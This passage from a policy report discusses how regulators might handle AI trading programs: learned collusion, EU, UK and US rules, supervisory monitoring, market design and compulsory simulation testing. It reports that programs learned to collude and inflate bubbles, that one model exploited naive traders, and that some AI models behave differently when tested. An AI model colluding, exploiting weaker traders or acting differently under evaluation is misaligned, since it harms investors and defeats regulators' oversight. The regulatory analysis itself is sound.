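Simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed that programs can learn to do both. *The Star*'s report on the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet*, describes inflating and crashing a bubble as a type of collusion that is already illegal. That is true when people agree to do it, but much less clear when two firms each told a program to make money without asking how it would do so.

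In a paper for the same forum, Goldstein argues that regulators have relied on evidence of communication or intent because people can rarely keep colluding without them. Programs can, so a lack of such evidence does little to show that they are competing. Goldstein suggests that regulators may have to change their approach, and thinks the case for change is stronger for manipulation, which makes prices unstable. The paper does not propose a new legal test.

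Judging traders by the outcome instead could punish legitimate trading. In the earlier example, competing speculators each buy 40 units and push the price to 68, while colluding programs each buy 35 and stop at 67. Two competing firms that dislike risk could also stop at 67. If the cost of bearing the risk rises with the square of the position and comes to about 26 for 35 units, each firm would choose to buy 35. A regulator who treated a price of 67 as proof of collusion would punish these firms for being cautious, and they could comply only by taking more risk than they wanted.

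Judging by outcome also requires knowing what the price would otherwise have been, which is what SEBI and Jane Street disagree about.

It might be better to examine how the programs respond to one another. A regulator with copies of two firms' programs could force one to trade aggressively, as Dou and colleagues did, and see whether the other retaliates. Retaliation would be much stronger evidence of collusion than a high profit, though this test would miss programs that trade cautiously because of past bad luck.

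Regulators can also act when no firm has broken the law. Under Britain's Enterprise Act, they can investigate a market and impose remedies if something about it harms competition. Rathi (2026), who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that the FCA should expect to use such powers more often. These powers suit collusion by learning because they don't require proof of intent. But investigations are slow, and the programs may have changed by the time one ends.

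### The rules now in force

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how the EU's markets regulator interprets the existing rules. The briefing isn't binding, but most of the rules it explains are. The rules apply whenever software decides any detail of an order, such as its price, size or timing, even if a person approves the order before it goes out.

Firms must test a program before using it and again after any material change. They must also show that their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Before an order reaches an exchange, automatic controls check its price, value and size, and limit how many messages the program can send. Traders must not be able to override the strictest limits themselves or avoid them by splitting a large order into small ones. Firms must also be able to cancel all their outstanding orders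 in an emergency.

A firm remains fully responsible for software it buys. Its compliance staff need a general understanding of how its programs work, and ESMA concludes that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the programs' decisions. The EU's AI Act adds little here because its list of high-risk uses, which is open to review every year, doesn't include AI trading.

The testing rules are hard to apply to programs that learn. ESMA counts retraining as a possible material change and warns that many small adjustments can add up to one. A Q-learning program adjusts its scores after every trade, so it is unclear when to test it again.

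The rules also focus on orders that are too large, too fast or badly priced. A program that has learned to collude by buying 35 units instead of 40 would pass all these checks.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) describes how ten trading firms in Britain apply similar rules. All ten had adequate controls on orders, but some tested their programs against too few market conditions. Some considered misconduct mainly when reviewing trades afterwards, and some had compliance staff who knew too little to challenge the programmers. The regulator asked two firms for formal assurances that they would make progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

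American rules are less detailed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives, proposed specific rules for trading programs in 2015 but dropped them in 2020 in favour of broad principles for exchanges.

### What regulators have said about AI trading

Regulators mostly think that AI trading is not yet a threat to the financial system but could become one quickly. *AI in Trading* (2026), by the industry standards body FMSB, calls the use of advanced AI in financial markets "relatively nascent". *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament from a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says that financial firms have not adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system,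 but that the risks could grow rapidly.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports on an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the FCA. Of the financial firms that answered in full, 46% used AI agents that could act within set limits, another 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered every kind of financial work, so the shares for trading could be quite different.

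Other bodies are still mostly gathering information:

- IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a report on the risks of AI in capital markets in March 2025.
- The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national authorities, published a study of how to monitor AI adoption in October 2025. It has since drawn up 12 practices for responsible use, covering matters such as testing and incident management.
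- The CFTC held a forum on 28 October 2026 about how its rules apply to autonomous agents. Its chair, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable for software that trades crypto for its users, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026).
- The SEC withdrew a proposal in June 2025 that would have made brokers and advisers deal with conflicts of interest in software that steers investors.

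Breeden (2026) went furthest in questioning the present rules. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum, Breeden said that the rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it is probably unrealistic to have a person check everything agents do.

### Monitoring groups of programs

A supervisor who examines AI traders one at a time will miss any coordination they develop by learning from one another. The supervisor will also miss cases where many firms rely on the same AI model and sell the same shares at once. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of AI agents as well as individual ones.

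Supervisors would need better data to do this. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used public filings to test whether the returns of funds whose investment advisers disclose AI use move together more than those of other funds. It found no clear sign that they do, but the filings can't show who actually uses AI or which models they share. Even identifying the advisers that had disclosed AI use was unreliable, since two classifiers agreed only weakly. Meng and Chen say that supervisors should record when firms start using a model, where it comes from, which decisions it affects and when people overrule it.

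The EU already requires part of this. When a program decides on a trade, the firm must identify the program in its report to the regulator, but it need not disclose whether the program uses AI. With such records, a supervisor could look for the kind of retaliation that unexpected orders set off in the simulations by Dou and colleagues. It could find large orders with no news behind them, such as an index fund's routine purchases, and check whether the same few firms then trade more aggressively on unrelated news, which competing firms would have no reason to do.

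The burden would fall mainly on supervisors, who would have to investigate false alarms and guard a database of valuable trading secrets. Liquidity and the speed at which prices correct would change little. AI should make the supervisors' work cheaper. Rathi says that the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to monitor markets, and Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets* reports similar work in the United States. However, Adrian (2026) warns in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* that AI strategies may change too quickly for supervisors to follow in real time. Records they can study afterwards may be more useful than live alerts.

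### Tracking who gains and who loses

Supervisors usually judge a market by its spreads, its volatility and how quickly prices absorb news. These measures can improve while ordinary people lose more, as happened with the liquidity-taking program in the news experiment.

People can also lose more because they trade more. Suppose the spread on a share halves from 0.20 to 0.10, and an investor who used to buy and resell ten shares a month now trades 30. The investor's monthly cost rises from 2.00 to 3.00, even though every measure of the spread improves.

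SEBI's studies of Indian derivatives show that a regulator can calculate profits separately for individuals, foreign investors and trading firms. Other regulators that collect reports on every trade could do the same. The calculation wouldn't slow price adjustment or reduce liquidity, and it would be useful whichever view of AI traders turns out to be right.

The main risk is misreading the results. Individuals who trade heavily would lose money to human professionals too, so their losses don't prove that AI is to blame or that anyone broke the law. Changes in those losses would be more informative than their size, especially when a new kind of program enters one market but not a similar one.

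### Limits on size and borrowing

Limits on position size make it harder for one firm to move a small market to profit in a larger one, which is what SEBI accuses Jane Street of doing. SEBI has since capped each firm's net position in index options at 50 billion rupees during the day. The alleged bet in SEBI's main example was more than six times that limit.

The same remedy, a limit on size, is useless against programs that hold back. If a rule stopped each of the two speculators in the earlier example from buying more than 30 units, they would buy what a cartel would, and the price would stop at 66 instead of 68. Such a limit can therefore leave more mispricing than collusion by learning does.

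Limits on borrowing can prevent forced sales. The fund in the earlier example borrowed 80 to add to its own 80 and bought two units, then had to sell two-thirds of a unit when the price fell from 80 to 60. If a rule had limited its debt to 40, it would have bought only one and a half units, but its lender would not have made it sell any at 60. It would have held one and a half units when the asset was cheapest, instead of one and a third. The drawback is that the fund buys a quarter less at 80, so small mispricings last longer.

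Some recent evidence supports this mechanism. The Bank of England says that hedge funds cutting their borrowing seem to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026, and that heavily indebted funds could make a severe crisis worse. This evidence isn't about AI, but the AI models that bet on the next day's news took average positions of up to 14.6 times their wealth, which suggests that some AI traders would borrow too much if nobody stopped them.

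Breeden also raises the possibility of a shut-off that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. It could interrupt forced sales but would also stop anyone with money from buying at the low price. Adrian notes that such tools may be less effective where trading happens privately, away from exchanges.

### Batch auctions and other changes to market design

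Frequent batch auctions are a remedy for sniping. If auctions run every second and news makes a provider's offer too cheap, the provider has until the next auction to cancel it. If the offer is still there, snipers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price close to what the shares are now worth.

The likely savings from auctions are small, about 50p for every £10,000 of shares traded on the London Stock Exchange. Taiwan's switch away from auctions made smaller companies' prices more efficient but increased individuals' losses in those shares, so a regulator would be choosing between better prices and smaller losses for individuals.

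Albert Kyle and Jeongmin Lee proposed another design in 2017, the flow market, in which traders choose how many shares per second to buy or sell at each price, so nobody can take a large offer in an instant. LEEPS's *Flow Markets* summarises an experiment with people that compared this design with continuous trading. Prices in the flow market were less volatile and about equally accurate, and the gaps between traders' profits may have been smaller. Total trading volume was lower, though the difference shrank as people learned the system. These results are encouraging, but the experiment included no fast programs, so it didn't test whether the design protects people from them.

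These designs address speed, so they would do little about collusion. A regulator might reduce it in other ways, such as by setting larger price steps, since smaller ones sometimes widened the spread in Colliard and colleagues' simulations. But larger steps would also raise the minimum spread, which is one step.

Hiding past prices stopped programs from retaliating in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, but it would also deny everyone else the information in those prices. Publishing more data could help programs discover that their caution is unprofitable, but longer price histories made retaliation more effective.

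### Protecting individual traders

The most direct protection is to keep individuals out of markets where they usually lose. SEBI's tighter rules on derivatives reduced individuals' total losses this way, but not the average loss of those who stayed.

Keeping people out of a market can make prices less accurate, because their losses pay for other traders' research. In the earlier example based on Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, halving the noise traders' losses would cut the number of informed traders from 100 to 50. This is a good reason not to apply India's approach to every market. Accuracy matters less for options that expire within days, since their prices do little to guide real investment.

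As a less expensive protection, brokers could offer to cancel customers' limit orders automatically just before scheduled announcements, such as company results. People in the news experiment lost money mainly through offers they hadn't cancelled in time. The spread would probably widen briefly, and this would not help with unexpected news.

Warning people that programs may be trading might help limit bubbles, but experiments on this have had conflicting results. A warning could even backfire if people took it to mean that AI keeps prices accurate.

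### Testing AI traders among naive ones

An AI trader can behave well among its own copies and badly among weaker traders, as Gemini-3-Flash did. A regulator could therefore require firms to test AI traders in simulated markets that include trend followers, people who ignore the information in prices, and other firms' programs. The test should measure mispricing and the naive traders' earnings with and without the AI trader being tested.

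In Project Logos, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank are studying AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated markets. According to Breeden, the researchers want to know which features of the agents cause herding. The work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public aims such as stability. Firms might resist including such aims, because an agent that gave up profit to steady the market would earn less than its rivals.

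Simulated markets can give very different results each time, and in Saxena and colleagues' mixed markets some bubbles formed only after a long calm. Tests therefore need to be long and repeated many times. If a program causes a crash in one test out of 20, a firm needs 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that language models were less prone to runs on a fund than Q-learning programs but behaved less predictably, so language models probably need more tests.

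Such tests may also miss how AI traders behave in real markets. Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently when someone is testing them. Goldstein's point that programs can't tell a simulation from a real market is true of Q-learning, but it may not hold for these models. Some of the models in the forecasting market could also name the experiment. Firms would have to vary the tests and keep some of them secret.

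Testing costs money, which would burden small firms most and could leave fewer competitors in the market. Firms would also be slower to release improvements that help correct prices. These drawbacks seem small compared with the losses that a badly designed AI trader could cause, particularly if the rules require the longest tests only for programs that trade large amounts.

Test records would also help with the legal problem of intent. A firm that had watched its program inflate bubbles in a simulation and used it anyway could hardly say it didn't know the risk. This gives firms a reason to avoid testing, so the tests would have to be compulsory.
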